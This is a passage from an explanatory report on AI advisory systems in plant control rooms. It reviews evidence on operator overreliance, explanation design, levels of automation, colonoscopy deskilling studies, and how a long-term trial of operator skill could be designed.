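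Average results can hide this difference, because familiar faults are much more common than new ones. Yet a plant keeps people on shift largely for the new ones. An adviser that recognises an unfamiliar fault and gives no diagnosis, as the Idaho system was meant to, should therefore be safer than one that always gives its best guess. The operator would then have to find the cause without help, and would need to have kept the skill to do so.

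### Explaining the advice or asking first

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people spot bad advice, as designers often hope. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on a computer too much, and they reduce overreliance mainly when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem from scratch.

The advisory systems described earlier differ in how well they meet that condition. If the Idaho system reports a leak in one section of pipe, an operator can compare the flow into the section with the flow out of it, which is much easier than searching the whole plant. But some of the advice from Dupré and Grossetête's system depends on iodine and xenon, which operators can't measure, so an explanation might persuade them to accept the advice without giving them any way to check it.

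Longer explanations don't necessarily help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used an AI model's advice to predict other people's incomes or whether offenders would commit another crime. Some also saw a written analysis by a large language model. The analysis didn't significantly change how accurate they were or how much they relied on the advice, whether they saw it all at once or in stages.

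Asking people to decide before they see the advice has better support. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several kinds of prompt on people who were writing with an AI's help and had to judge whether its plans and drafts contained mistakes. People prompted to think about the plan's assumptions missed the fewest mistakes, and people given "what-if" prompts missed the most. That difference was small, but it was the only statistically significant one between the prompts. If the result carries over from writing to running a plant, an operator who works through what-if questions on a quiet night may end up worse at catching errors than one who has to list the advice's assumptions.

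An adviser that waits for the operator's diagnosis before giving its own slows the response to an emergency. In the earlier example, the operator took five minutes to make a diagnosis and 1.25 minutes to check the adviser's, so waiting would lose the time the adviser was supposed to save. A plant could avoid this by having the adviser ask first about slow drifts in quiet hours and answer immediately in an emergency. Operators would then practise on minor problems and still get quick help in serious ones, but nobody seems to have tested this on a control room crew.

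Another possibility, proposed by Abbas and colleagues, is software that predicts from an operator's actions whether they are about to fail, and gives advice only then. Amazu and colleagues' better model identified about 78 per cent of the failures in their experiment, and about 84 per cent of its predictions of failure were correct. These figures overstate how well the method would work in real time, because the model used information such as the total number of alarms, which is known only when the scenario is over. A live version would have to make its predictions earlier, with less information.

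All of these designs aim to help people judge advice better when they receive it, which is different from keeping them skilled without it. *Trusting the Tool* mentions research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. Bainbridge suspected something similar about displays. People remember information better when they have to think about its meaning, so she wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a display so clear that they took it in without thinking. The best display for a fast response might be a poor one for learning how the plant works.

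### How much of the decision to leave to the operator

An advisory system can stop at the diagnosis or also recommend what to do. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) studied the effect of such choices in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises as the machine moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and as it does more of the work at any of these stages.

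A higher degree of automation clearly improved performance while the automation worked, and tended to reduce workload. When the automation failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and had lower situation awareness. This harm was most likely where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The 2025 air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues fits this pattern, because people resolved missed conflicts faster after working with less automation.

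This suggests that an adviser for an underused crew should present the evidence and perhaps name the likely cause, and let the operators choose the remedy. Most of the advisers described earlier also recommend an action, and Onnasch and colleagues found more trouble after a failure when automation went that far.

If an advisory system stops at the diagnosis, the operator takes longer to decide and may choose the wrong remedy. A plant that expects its advisory system to work nearly all the time could reasonably accept worse performance when it fails. That is less attractive if the system tends to fail in exactly the unfamiliar emergencies the crew is there to handle. The lower workload, which most designers would count as a benefit, is also a drawback for operators who already have too little to do.

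The meta-analysis is better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size in a plant. It combined experiments from different fields. The failures occurred during the experiments, usually after a fairly short time with the automation, so the results can't show what happens to someone's skill after a year of using it.

### Unaided skill after months of use

The closest evidence on longer use comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. AI software can mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves. It is an advisory system because the doctor still decides what they are.

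In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The software then switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the software was introduced.

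Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more people. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true fall could have been slight or very large. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the doctors were mainly missing less serious ones.

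This was an observational study, so the software may not have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The link remained after Budzyń and colleagues allowed for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, points out that the season, a general trend or other differences between the patients could also explain the result.

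Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on the days without it. According to Scientific American, Budzyń and colleagues think that continuous use can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they decide without AI. Doctors might correct poor attention as soon as somebody pointed it out, but they would need retraining to regain a lost skill.

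A later trial in Norway found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

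| Doctors | Before using AI | While using AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the two phases were nearly ten months apart on average, so the trial does cover use over months, but it was too small to rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23 per cent, which is close to the fall in Poland, so both results could be right.

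The software also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors did find more while using it. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this improvement to last after the software was removed, as it would if the software had trained them. Their rate remained somewhat higher, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This is weak evidence against the idea that people learn a skill just by using a good advisory system.

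Doctors who do colonoscopies practise constantly and find something in about a quarter of their patients, while a plant operator may diagnose a serious fault only once every few years. If the doctors' unaided performance can slip despite that practice, operators may be at greater risk. However, an adviser would have less effect on operators whose skill had already faded through lack of use. The medical studies also tested whether people noticed something on a screen, so they can't show how an adviser affects the ability to trace a fault through a plant, the kind of diagnosis that gave the airline pilots in Casner's study the most trouble.

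### Measuring readiness over months

None of the control room trials described here measured operators' alertness over a long quiet period, or their unaided performance after months with an adviser. The formaldehyde scenarios lasted 15 to 18 minutes. Abbas and colleagues recorded pulse, skin conductance and eye movements, but only while people were dealing with a fault or about to meet one. The two certified operators who tried the French reactor adviser were testing its recommendations. The proposal to relieve underuse with an adviser therefore lacks direct evidence for its two main claims, that the extra decisions keep operators alert and that they preserve operators' ability to cope without the adviser.

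Realistic settings for such a trial exist. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* describes an experiment in a replica of an electricity company's control room, with 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. The experiment examined how operators used the recommendations, and tested them individually instead of in crews because of Covid restrictions.

Researchers could adapt the Norwegian design to a plant. Crews would diagnose faults on a simulator without help, work with the adviser for six months, and then diagnose new faults without it. Other crews would take the same tests but work without the adviser in between, so the researchers could separate its effect from ordinary forgetting and from practice at the tests.

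The study's size would be a difficulty. If operators could diagnose 80 per cent of the faults at the start, researchers would need about 290 attempts before and 290 after, by the usual formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 70 per cent. With 24 operators, each would have to attempt about 12 faults each time, and somewhat more in practice, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. A fault is also unfamiliar only the first time an operator sees it, so the researchers would have to invent at least 24 plausible faults and make the second dozen no easier than the first.
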